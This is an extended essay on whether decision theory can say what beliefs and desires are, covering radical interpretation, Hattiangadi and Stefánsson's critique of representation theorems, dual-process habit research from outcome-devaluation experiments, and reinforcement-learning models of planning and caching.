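Lewis and Davidson had an answer to the Holmes example. For them, fitting decision theory is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so the missing assumption isn't a guess about psychology. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether, on this view, an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a woman called Karla could work out what she believes. They argue that each existing theorem leaves several interpretations open, demands too much of ordinary people, or requires information that the interpreter can't get from physical facts.

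Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis and Davidson both used, has the first fault. In this theory, preferences are about whether propositions are true, and a proposition that is bound to be true has a utility of zero. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use two propositions as an example: that Karla will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. The numbers below are one way to fill in the example.

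| | London: probability | London: utility | Copenhagen: probability | Copenhagen: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second interpretation | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

We get the second row by multiplying each probability by one plus the utility, and dividing each utility by the same amount. If no possibility has a utility of −1 or less, we can do this for everything Karla has an attitude to, and the new probabilities will still obey the laws of probability. The order of the utilities stays the same, so her preferences do too. But she thinks the Copenhagen proposition is more likely than the London one in the first interpretation, and less likely in the second. Presumably there is a fact about which proposition she thinks is more likely, but we can't learn it from her preferences.

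Savage avoided this problem with stronger conditions, but they introduce the second fault. For any consequence, Karla must have preferences about an act that produces it in every state. If she thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, there has to be an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Later work has reduced the number of such acts to two, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even these may be impossible. It would be strange if having beliefs required having preferences about impossible acts.

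Two other repairs to Jeffrey's theory have the third fault. James Joyce added facts about which things Karla thinks more likely, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley added preferences about conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no way to offer her a choice between the two conditionals.

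They don't claim to have ruled out a successful future theorem. They also assume that Karla's beliefs are mostly definite. Lewis allowed that some might not be, and gave a compulsive thief's confused desires as an example of real indeterminacy, but that example doesn't show that an ordinary opinion about snow is indeterminate.

### Ways to choose between interpretations

Lewis argued in 1983 that even if Karl is a perfect maximiser, all the facts about his evidence and behaviour leave open radically different interpretations of his beliefs and desires, as Elliott (2021) explains in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. In one of Elliott's examples, three possibilities differ only in ways that will never affect what Karl perceives or does. On one interpretation, Karl gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and values them at 3, 6 and 9. On another, he gives them probabilities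 of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and values them at 7, 7 and 5. Both give the group a total probability of 0.6 and a probability-weighted average value of 7, so Karl would behave in the same way whether he thought the third possibility the likeliest of the three or ruled it out.

We may learn even less than this from behaviour. If someone always takes coffee, then to find out how she ranks tea and juice, we need to know what she would choose if there were no coffee. But Lewis relied on facts about what people would do if their *evidence* were different. If she finds the coffee jar empty, she may also conclude that her flatmate was up all night, and make him a cup of tea. Her choice then doesn't show how she ranked tea and juice before.

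Lewis proposed using his principle of charity to choose among interpretations that fit equally well, favouring those that attribute reasonable beliefs and desires. Elliott notes that Lewis gave little argument that this would rule out enough interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that we would need to know how Karla, the person being interpreted, understood her evidence and what she believed before she had it.

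Lewis also thought that some properties are more natural than others. Being green, for instance, is more natural than being green until 2030 and blue afterwards. This difference might help us decide what someone's words refer to. It helps much less in choosing between the two interpretations of Karla, since neither set of probabilities seems more natural than the other.

The computer scientists Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that favouring simple explanations of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify what she wants if she may be irrational. To study whether an AI system could learn what she wants by watching her, they divided the explanation of her behaviour into a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns that goal into actions. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way of achieving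 it. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that some absurd explanations, such as one on which she wanted to do everything she does, are almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. They concluded that we need assumptions about people's rationality or goals that we can't get from behaviour. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions, that people plan almost perfectly and that we already know their goals in some tasks, and had mixed results.

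### Evidence from outside the choices

A psychologist studying the two walkers can use evidence that Lewis's interpreter did not have. She can ask them how likely they think rain is. She can check whether the second walker is more surprised when it rains, or find out what the walkers have seen. If it has rained on half of all similar mornings and they both know this, a probability of 1/2 is more plausible than 1/4. Perhaps she can also use recordings of their brain activity.

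She can also change what they believe. Suppose both walkers hear a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain and accept it completely. This lowers the first walker's probability of rain and slightly raises the second's. For the first walker, taking the umbrella is still worth 6, but leaving it is now worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she leaves it at home. For the second, taking it is worth 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 and leaving it is worth about 4.7, so she takes it.

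The walkers finally choose differently, but their choices help us identify their earlier beliefs only because we assumed they both believed the forecast. We need some other reason to think they did, such as what we know about how people respond to forecasts they trust. The psychologist can take some beliefs for granted while she investigates others, so this is no obstacle for her. It is more of an obstacle for Lewis and Davidson, whose interpreter has to start without knowing anything the person believes, wants or means.

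A forecaster who only needs to predict what the walkers will do on the mornings she has been studying can use either set of numbers, because both give the same predictions. She needs to know which set is right only if something might change the walkers' beliefs without changing their desires, as the new forecast did, or the reverse. Someone who wants to explain the walkers' actions needs the right numbers even for a morning when both take their umbrellas. One takes hers because she thinks rain is as likely as not, and the other because she would hate to get wet, although she expects a dry day.

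## Habits as an objection to the elucidatory use

The two walkers who made the same choice had different beliefs and desires, but each acted on the ones she had. A walker who takes her umbrella out of habit, prompted by the sight of the door, may not be acting on any belief about rain or desire to stay dry. If people often act like this, a theory on which their actions maximise expected utility may be a poor guide to what beliefs and desires are. Psychologists first learned to distinguish these two kinds of action by studying rats.

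### Two processes behind one action

A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever will soon press it steadily. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson describes two processes that could be responsible. In a goal-directed process, the rat presses because it knows that pressing produces food and it currently wants food. In a habitual process, each piece of food strengthens a link between the rat's surroundings and pressing. Once the link is strong enough, the surroundings trigger a press whether or not the rat wants food. According to Dickinson's dual-process theory, both processes control instrumental actions, which are actions that animals and people learn because of their consequences.

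We can't tell which process is at work by watching the rat press. Around 1980 Christopher Adams and Dickinson distinguished the two using outcome devaluation, which makes a reward unattractive after training to see whether the trained action stops. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. Then they made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, which put them off it, and returned them to the lever.

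This time pressing the lever produced nothing. If it had still delivered food that the rats now disliked, they could have learned from that experience to stop pressing. Without that experience, a rat had a reason to press less only if it knew which food the lever used to produce and no longer wanted that food.

Rats that had developed an aversion to the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats that had developed an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference, and at least some of the pressing must have been goal-directed. But the first group didn't stop pressing completely. Butterfill's *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* discusses why devaluation reduced the pressing if it was a habit, and why any pressing continued if it was goal-directed.

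Dickinson answered that both processes were at work. In *Actions and Habits* (2018), he and Omar Pérez describe two systems that run in parallel and whose effects add together. Suppose wanting the food accounts for seven presses a minute and habit for three. The rat will press ten times a minute while it likes the food and three times once it doesn't.

Training can make an action more habitual. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training matters only because a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences pauses without food, and so loses track of the connection between pressing and food.

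A study of three- and four-year-olds by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, which Butterfill describes in his slides on *habitual evidence*, supports this explanation. Some of the children could choose between two actions, which played different video clips. The others had only one action available at a time, but performed each action as often as the first group. The experimenters then showed the children one of the clips until they were tired of it. When both actions were available, the children who had trained with a choice picked the action that played the other clip, while the rest picked both actions equally often.

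Studies of brain damage also suggest that there are two processes. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area, at the front of the brain, keep pressing for devalued food even after little training. Rats with damage to the nearby infralimbic area remain sensitive to devaluation even after a lot of training. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because if only prelimbic damage had an effect, "habit" might just be our name for what a rat does when its single system for choosing works badly.

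Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf used stress to look for the same division in people. If goal-directed control is slower and more demanding than habit, stress should weaken it. In their 2010 study, people learned two actions that earned two different foods, then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Before the final test, some of them held a hand in ice-cold water while someone watched. The others favoured the action that had earned the food they still wanted, but the stressed people's choices depended much less on what they wanted.

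However, the stress result might arise because stress strengthens habits, or only because it makes people worse at working out what to do. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues point out in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) that this problem affects devaluation tests in general, because someone who keeps responding could have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. To show that habits grow with practice, we need to vary the amount of practice.

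### Attempts to produce habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have done this in 2009. Their subjects pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they were full. The 16 people who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but the 15 who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016 to find a reliable way of producing this effect, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's study.

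| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48, or 96 over two days |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 over three days |
| Press a key for sweets or corn chips | 64 | two 8-minute sessions | twelve over three days |
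| Press a key for sweets or popcorn | 51 | one session | six over three days |

To devalue the shock, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. People then pressed the pedal for that wrist 74 per cent less often than before, and the pedal for the other wrist only 2 per cent less often. The amount of training made no clear difference. In the experiment with corn chips, the group trained for longer had pressed 8,642 times on average and the other group 1,897 times, but both were equally sensitive to devaluation. One comparison in the noise experiment suggested habits after 48 trials, but people who had done 96 trials showed no such effect.

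De Wit and colleagues did not conclude that people have no habits. Their subjects kept responding for devalued rewards to some extent in every experiment. Perhaps the training was too short for habits to form, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. Or perhaps people form habits in the laboratory but can easily override them when nothing distracts them.

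Two other groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, later repeated Tricomi's study and also found no effect of longer training. But many of their subjects barely changed their behaviour after devaluation. Both groups suggested that a single day of training was enough to form habits, so more training could add little.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, a later study from Málaga, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that people had kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill because they still wanted it, perhaps for later. They therefore had 107 students earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which were worth the same amount of money. After one or three days of training, the students learned that one of these rewards would now cost them money. The length of training again made no difference to how much less they responded for that reward than for the other.

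When the researchers sorted the students by how far they had adjusted, 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days fell into the more flexible group, compared with 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If practice had produced habits, we would expect the opposite. Students in the less flexible group also rated the devalued reward as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some hadn't understood or accepted that it had lost its value. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies, they found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also tended to reduce their pressing less. These correlations were weak, at about 0.20 and 0.28, so they don't show that all the persistent pressing was goal-directed.

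Other recent results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone app made people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the people who engaged most with the app were more likely to remain goal-directed, although they got more training and more rewards. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, from 2025, used a different test, in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. In three experiments, people with three days of extra training slowed their key pressing as much as people with less training. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, also from 2025, describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude roughly half the subjects in one version and 30 per cent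 in another.

The clearest evidence of human habits comes from making people respond quickly. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues trained people to respond to signals and then changed which response was correct. After long practice people often gave the old response, but only if they had very little time to prepare. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared this method with devaluation. They gave two groups, of 29 and 28 people, the same training of 1,440 trials per person over six days. In the final test, people used sounds to time their responses, which were due between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after they saw the signal.

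In the group with changed responses, people who had less than half a second to respond were right 89 per cent of the time when the old response still applied and 64 per cent of the time when it had changed. With more than 0.8 seconds, the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to about 8. In the devaluation group, extra time made much less difference. People's knowledge of which signal went with which outcome had also fallen, from 93 per cent correct at the start of training to 79 per cent at the end. Rafei and colleagues therefore think that many apparent habits in devaluation tests are goal-directed actions by people who are wrong about the outcome. They had no group with little training, so we can't tell how many of the quick errors came from practice. They also note that rodent studies have had trouble replicating devaluation results.

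Some psychologists would explain even quick errors without appealing to habits. *Toward an increased understanding of suboptimal behavior from a goal-directed perspective*, a research project, applies this approach to slips people make when they are tired or short of time. If the approach works for every such slip, an objection to decision theory that depends on human habits will fail. I think the evidence from rats and from quick errors makes it likely that habits sometimes control what people do. But we don't know how often this happens outside the laboratory, and the usual test for it is less reliable in people than psychologists once hoped.

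### From habits to an objection

Dickinson describes the goal-directed process as combining a belief about what an action causes with a desire for the outcome. This raises the questions of what these beliefs and desires are and how exactly they lead to action, and decision theory seems to answer both. In *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?*, Butterfill argues that it can't, using these steps:

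1. Decision theory elucidates subjective probability and utility.
2. These notions feature in the goal-directed process, which maximises expected utility.
3. Habitual processes dominate some instrumental actions.
4. Habitual and goal-directed processes can pull in opposing directions.
5. So some actions don't maximise expected utility.
6. So decision theory doesn't elucidate subjective probability and utility, and the first claim is false.

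To see how the fifth step follows, suppose the original walker puts the chance of rain at 0.05 on clear mornings. Taking her umbrella still has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. On a clear morning when she has plenty of time, she leaves it. On another when she is in a hurry, the sight of the door triggers her habit and she takes it. Her beliefs and desires are the same on both mornings, so the expected utilities are too. Since she acts differently, at least one of her actions fails to maximise expected utility.

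If we tried to avoid this by treating "carrying an umbrella when in a hurry" as a separate outcome with a higher utility, the new utility would fit the walker's choices without measuring anything she wanted. She doesn't care more about having an umbrella when she is late. Thoma's flatmate made the same kind of change when he added the important meeting to his model, but the meeting mattered to Thoma.

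The sixth step depends on Jeffrey's assumption that people's actions maximise expected utility, which his account uses to say what probability and utility are. If we have no reason to expect actual choices to satisfy the axioms, we can't use this assumption to infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices.

The woman with the laptop and the pencil valued a book at 1/4, on a scale from 0 for the pencil to 1 for the laptop. Suppose she now thinks the chance of rain is only 0.1. The gamble "laptop if it rains, pencil if not" is then worth 0.1 to her, so she should choose the book. But suppose we put the gamble on the left, and a habit from some earlier game makes her pick whatever is on the left. Using Ramsey's method, we would infer that her probability for rain is at least 1/4. If we swap the sides and she takes the book, we would infer that it is at most 1/4. If we never swap them,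 we won't notice the mistake.

We could reject Butterfill's second claim and say that decision theory's notions of belief and desire aren't the ones in the goal-directed process. We would then still need an account of the beliefs and desires in that process, and we wouldn't know which psychological states, if any, the theory described. Butterfill accepts that Jeffrey might still have elucidated the notions Jeffrey himself was interested in.

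### Laws that define rationality

Davidson wrote in 1987 that the laws of decision theory "are not empirical generalisations about all agents". He thought they define what it means to be rational. On this view, the hurried walker is no more a counterexample to decision theory than someone who adds up a bill wrongly is a counterexample to arithmetic.

In his slides, Butterfill treats this as conceding the objection. He wants to know what it is for a particular person to have a particular preference, so that we can use the preference to explain what she did. We can learn from a definition of rationality how the walker's choices would fit together if she were rational, but not what her wish to stay dry consists in when she isn't.

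But Butterfill worries that this may be unfair to Davidson, who also used decision theory to characterise beliefs and desires. Perhaps Davidson thought that we understand these states by understanding the ideal they are meant to match. This would bring him close to a different reply, which appeals to the purpose of the processes behind our actions. Butterfill also suspects that Davidson never worked out in detail how to deal with systematic violations of the axioms.

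Davidson's interpreter tries to make sense of people by finding their choices largely reasonable. The interpreter can treat an occasional lapse as a mistake. But the walker takes her umbrella in sunshine every time she is late. An interpreter who tried to find this pattern reasonable might conclude that she values umbrellas more when she is in a hurry, which is false. To avoid this error, the interpreter has to know that a habit is responsible, and decision theory doesn't include habits.

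### A good approximation

We could instead accept that habits cause some failures and reply that decision theory is close enough, because a habit forms when an action has brought rewards. While circumstances stay much the same, the habit will usually lead people to do what they would have chosen anyway. The walker's habit may have formed during a wet winter, and on wet mornings it leads her to take an umbrella without having to think.

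This is a good defence of the predictive use. Suppose that over 100 mornings the walker takes her umbrella on all 60 that look wet and leaves it behind on 37 of the 40 that look clear. A forecaster who assumes that she maximises expected utility will be right 97 times. That is accurate enough for many purposes, and a model that included her habits might be harder to use without being much more accurate. The forecaster needs to be careful when the value of an outcome has just changed, or when people have to act very quickly. But even just after a devaluation, most people in the shock experiment behaved much as the model would predict.

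Those 97 successes matter less to someone who wants to explain the walker's beliefs and desires, because habit alone may have produced all 60 of her actions on the wet mornings. Butterfill therefore says that this reply changes the subject, because it defends using decision theory to predict behaviour, whereas the objection was to using it to say what beliefs and desires are.

He also makes the stronger claim that if we identify beliefs and desires with the constructs of decision theory, people whose actions break the axioms have no beliefs or desires. I think this goes too far. Lewis required only that a person's states "more or less" fit the theory, and an account of what belief and desire are could allow for some interference.

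However, a habit can produce an entire action without the person's desires playing any part, whereas the slight air resistance on Friedman's falling ball changes the result only a little. We can't treat such an action as an approximate result of her beliefs and desires, even if they would have produced exactly the same action. An approximate account therefore needs some way to exclude these actions.

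### Limiting the theory to goal-directed processes

The simplest way to set habits aside is to make the theory about goal-directed processes instead of actions. We could say that these processes maximise expected utility, and that actions do so only when these processes control them. The hurried walker is then not a counterexample, because her goal-directed process favoured leaving the umbrella even though habit controlled her action. Butterfill once thought this was the most interesting reply.

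Habits do make preferences harder to measure. Ramsey's method uses a person's choices, so we would first have to find out which choices came from the goal-directed process. If the effects of the habitual and goal-directed systems add together, as Dickinson and Pérez think, we can't always classify an action as one or the other. In the example with ten presses a minute, both systems might contribute to each press. We would have to work out what the goal-directed process would have done alone, perhaps by giving people plenty of time to think.

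Outcome devaluation can help separate the processes, but we can interpret the test only if we know whether the person still wants the outcome. With the snacks, someone who kept pressing because she wanted popcorn for later looked like someone with a habit, and researchers needed other evidence, such as how pleasant she said she found the food, to tell the difference. Psychologists can use many kinds of evidence, so this isn't a problem for them. But it means that we can't derive a person's desires from her choices and the axioms alone, and being able to do so was one of the attractions of Ramsey's method.

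Butterfill raises a different problem, which is to explain what makes an outcome *rewarding*. In the dual-process theory, what an animal or a person wants seems to play two roles. A desire for the outcome helps to drive the goal-directed process, but an outcome also has to be rewarding to strengthen a habit.

The same preferences may both guide actions and make their outcomes rewarding. Food would then reward a hungry rat because the rat prefers having food to not having it. But decision theory describes only how preferences combine with beliefs to select an action, not how getting what we prefer strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response. If that is also part of what a preference does, decision theory gives only part of the account, and Butterfill doesn't see how to extend it. I find this less worrying than he does, because a theory can explain what something is without listing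 all its effects. We may be able to say what a desire is without saying how satisfying it leads to learning.

The other possibility is that something other than preference makes outcomes rewarding to the habitual process. Decision theory could then give a full account of preference, but the two processes might promote different outcomes. In Butterfill's imagined case, bananas are rewarding and chocolate is aversive to a person's habitual processes, but the person's preferences are the other way round. If the processes can differ this much, we need to explain why they usually work together.

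Some experiments support this. In his lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion*, Butterfill distinguishes preferences from primary motivational states such as hunger, thirst and disgust, which are closely linked to biological needs. He tells a story about Dickinson, who ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine and was sick. The next day, Dickinson was thirsty and went straight back to the melon stall. His appetite faded only when he saw the melon, and when he managed a bite, it disgusted him. It is unclear why he went to the stall if he was already averse to melon, or how one harmless bite could have made him averse if he wasn't.

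Butterfill answers that he already had the aversion but still had the preference. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found something similar in rats in 1991. Rats that had pressed a lever for sugar solution kept pressing for it after becoming ill, until they had tasted it again. In 1992 Balleine found a similar effect with hunger. Rats that have learned to press for a food while hungry press less when full only after they have eaten that food on a full stomach and learned that it is worth less to them then. Dayan draws on related experiments to argue that deciding whether an action is worth doing at all involves a different motivational process from choosing among several actions.

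These findings make it more plausible that rewards for the habitual process don't depend on preferences, but they don't show this directly, because the rats' lever-pressing was mostly goal-directed. They show that a preference can survive for a while after an aversion has formed. Butterfill suggests that primary motivational states directly influence only processes that respond to a stimulus, including habits. He thinks this idea is implicit in Dickinson and Balleine's work, although he couldn't find in the sources he checked exactly the distinction it relies on, between processes driven by stimuli and those driven by expected outcomes.

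If he is right, decision theory might accurately describe Dickinson's preference for melon as he walked to the stall, but it would leave out the disgust that stopped him eating it. We would also need to explain how preferences and primary motivational states usually come to agree, so that a thirsty person generally both wants a drink and enjoys it. Experience of the outcome seems to be part of the explanation, since one taste changed what the rats and Dickinson went looking for. But decision theory starts from the preferences an agent already has, so it can't explain how tasting the melon changed Dickinson's.

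## The reply that habits are only a way of maximising

If decision theory is only about goal-directed processes, it doesn't cover habits. The reply that Butterfill now finds most promising, in *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?*, is that it covers both, because goal-directed and habitual processes both have the function of maximising expected utility. Both have limits that lead to mistakes, but the reply treats these limits as implementation details. Maximising expected utility is the computational description of both processes, just as addition is the computational description of a cash register.

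On this reply, the hurried walker fails to maximise expected utility when she takes her umbrella on a clear morning, but her failure doesn't matter. A cash register with a sticking key sometimes prints the wrong total, but it is still a machine for adding, and we need to understand addition to explain what its digits stand for. In the same way, people's actions don't have to obey the axioms, as long as the function of the processes that select them is to maximise expected utility.

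### Planning and caching

Butterfill mentions three ways to build a system that maximises utility. The system could imagine the consequences of each possible action and judge how good they would be, estimate the best action from past rewards, or do both. Reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take, provides algorithms for the first two.

A system that uses *planning* remembers what each action leads to and how good each result is, and combines the two when it has to choose. On a clear morning, the walker's planning gives leaving the umbrella its expected utility of 9.5, and taking it 5. If an action leads to a situation where she has to choose again, planning uses the value of the best action available there:

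value of an action = sum over the situations it may lead to of (probability of the situation × value of the best action in it)

A system that uses *caching* stores one number for each action in each situation, which estimates how well the action turns out. After each action, it compares the reward with the stored number. The difference is the prediction error, and the system adds a fraction of it, α, to the stored number:

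new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Suppose that after a wet winter the walker's stored values are 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. One day she forgets it and stays dry, which is worth 10 to her. The prediction error is 10 − 4 = 6, so if α is 0.1, the value of leaving it rises to 4.6. After another dry day without it, the value rises to 4.6 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 5.14, and caching now favours leaving it, as planning would have done on the first clear morning.

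Caching is quick because the walker only has to compare two stored numbers. But the number 4 contains no information about rain or wet clothes. If she buys a good raincoat, planning can take it into account the same day, while her stored values won't change until she has gone out in the rain without her umbrella. Caching would explain in the same way why well-trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

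Many rewards arrive only after several actions. Caching deals with this by using the stored value of the next situation in place of the rewards still to come, so a reward that is better than expected raises the stored values of earlier actions one step at a time.

### Choosing between the two processes

A creature that both plans and caches needs a way to choose between the two when they disagree. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that it should rely on whichever is more certain. In their model, each system estimates an action's value and the uncertainty of that estimate, measured as a variance. If planning gives an action a value of 0.6 with a variance of 0.03, and caching gives it 0.8 with a variance of 0.02, the model uses 0.8 because its variance is smaller. It would still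 use the caching estimate if that were the lower value.

Planning makes better use of limited experience, because it can immediately apply a new observation to every action that might lead to the same situation. But a brain can't search every possible future, so the model adds error to planning's estimates for each step of the search. Caching learns more slowly but avoids this error, because it only looks up a stored number.

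Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that had to press a lever and then go to a food tray. Planning controlled the pressing at first, and caching took over after long training. Planning still controlled going to the tray, because that action was only one step from the food. If the rat could earn two foods with two different actions, planning also kept control of both actions, because the rat had less experience of each. Experiments with real rats had found the same pattern, although the evidence about the tray was weaker.

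Some economists had described impulses as interfering with a rational part of the mind. In this model, both systems are instead "pursuing identical rational ends", as Butterfill's reply requires. But the model isn't evidence for this claim, because it was built in as an assumption. Both simulated systems learned from the same rewards, so the simulations couldn't have shown that habits and plans have different aims.

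Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, thought the error added to planning was an ad hoc way of representing limits on time, memory and energy, and modelled time directly instead. In their model, planning always gives the right answer but takes time, so an animal should plan only if it expects to gain more from knowing an action's true value than it could earn in the time planning takes.

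Suppose the walker's habitual system assigns a value of 6 to taking the umbrella, and equal probabilities to leaving it being worth 2 or 8. Leaving it is worth 5 on average, so if she doesn't stop to think, she will take it. If she thinks and finds that leaving it is worth 2, she will still take it and gain nothing from thinking. If she finds that leaving it is worth 8, she will leave it and gain 2. Her expected gain from thinking is therefore 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.

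If thinking takes four seconds and each second is worth 0.1 to her, she gives up 0.4 by thinking, so she should think. If she is late and each second is worth 0.5, she gives up 2, so she should act on habit. She may then take an umbrella she would have been better off without, even though her way of deciding was good.

Keramati and colleagues support their model with an old observation about rats in mazes. Rats often pause at a junction and look one way and then the other before choosing, but they do this less after long training. The earlier model doesn't predict this decline, because its planning never stops, even when caching is in control. The two models also make different predictions about a well-trained animal choosing between two actions, one of which earns a much better reward. The 2011 model predicts that the choice will become habitual, since the animal no longer needs exact values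 to know which action is better, whereas the 2005 model predicts that planning will stay in control. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

They also acknowledge that an animal doesn't always have perfect information when it plans. If it has just started a new task, it may waste time thinking before it knows enough for thinking to help.

### A test in people

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues tested whether people use both planning and caching. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each, and began each round by choosing between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own pair of options, but 30 per cent of the time it led to the other symbol's pair. Players then chose one option from the pair they reached and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning changed slowly, so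 players had to keep learning.

Suppose someone chooses the first symbol, unexpectedly gets the second symbol's pair, and wins. Simple caching makes her more likely to choose the first symbol again, because a reward followed it. Planning makes her more likely to choose the second symbol, because that symbol leads more reliably to the option that was just rewarded.

People's choices showed both effects. Fourteen of the 17 participants tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, ten took account of whether it had led to its usual pair, and seven did both. The researchers fitted a model that combined the two methods, and the weights were typically 61 per cent for caching and 39 per cent for planning. A brain signal that they had expected to reflect caching alone reflected both methods, in proportions that matched people's choices. They took this to suggest that the two methods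 are more closely integrated than the idea of separate systems implies.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that someone who only plans, but misunderstands the task, can easily look like someone who uses both planning and habit. It also reports ample evidence that people often misunderstand the task. So we can't take the 61 per cent as a measure of how much people rely on habit.

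### Habits that ignore value

A more basic doubt is whether habits involve stored values at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, developed a model in which an action becomes habitual because the agent repeats it, whatever the result. In a simple version, each habit has a strength between 0 and 1, and taking the action moves it, say, a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. If the walker's umbrella habit has a strength of 0.8, it rises to 0.82 when she takes her umbrella, even if the day is dry and carrying it is a nuisance.

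Such a habit can still be useful if the goal-directed process originally chose the action. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation in which one action was rewarded half the time and another never was, until the two swapped after 1,000 rounds. The goal-directed system soon learned that the second action was now better. The habit system favoured the first until long after the swap, when the agent had been choosing the second more consistently. On this view, caching is another kind of goal-directed control rather than a model of habit, because it selects actions by their expected value, as planning does. This would explain why signals for planning and caching appear in the same parts of the brain.

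Some recent evidence supports the proposal. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In one part of the brain, the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, depended on how predictable the mouse's movement was from the sound. It fell as the mice learned the task and rose when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the sounds, but it didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating this release made the mice more likely to repeat the movement they had paired with a sound. But the mice couldn't have learned the task from this signal alone, because it contained no information about which movements earned rewards.

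The evidence from people is similar. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people. The best explanation combined fast working-memory learning with a slower, habit-like process, and neither worked like standard reinforcement learning. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found that successful models of people's choices need a richer memory of the past than a single running estimate of reward. These findings cast doubt on the caching rule as an account of human learning, whether or not we call it habit.

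If habits ignore value, it is hard to see how the habitual process itself could aim at maximising, though the system as a whole might. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research on mice, suggests in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that relying on what we have done before may free us to think about other decisions. Similarly, a shopkeeper might keep a list of the totals she charges most often. She isn't adding when she reads from the list, but it helps her get the bills right, provided she updates it when prices change. This keeps the main idea of Butterfill's reply, but the computational description then applies to the whole system and may not apply to each process in it.

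### Rational analysis and the cost of thinking

Researchers have applied the same idea to much more than habits. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed *rational analysis*, in which researchers first work out what problem a mental process solves and what the best solution would be in the environment where people normally face it. Forgetting, for example, may be useful even though it looks like a defect. Anderson and Lael Schooler found that the longer it has been since a word appeared in newspaper headlines, the less likely it is to appear the next day. A memory system that makes old information harder to retrieve may therefore keep available what a person is most likely to need.

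*Resource rationality*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in detail in 2020, also counts the resources that thinking uses. On this view, the best of the decision methods available to a brain with limited time and memory is the one that gives the highest expected utility after we subtract the value of those resources. Keramati and colleagues call their version "rationality of type II", and contrast it with economic theories in which people find the best action instantly.

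Suppose the walker faces 60 mornings that look wet and 40 that look clear. If she always takes her umbrella, her total expected utility is 100 × 5 = 500. If she thinks about it every morning, she will take it on the wet-looking ones and leave it on the clear ones, for a total of 60 × 5 + 40 × 9.5 = 680, minus the utility she loses by thinking. Thinking is worth it if she loses less than 1.8 each morning. She should think if the loss is 1, but always take the umbrella if it is 2.

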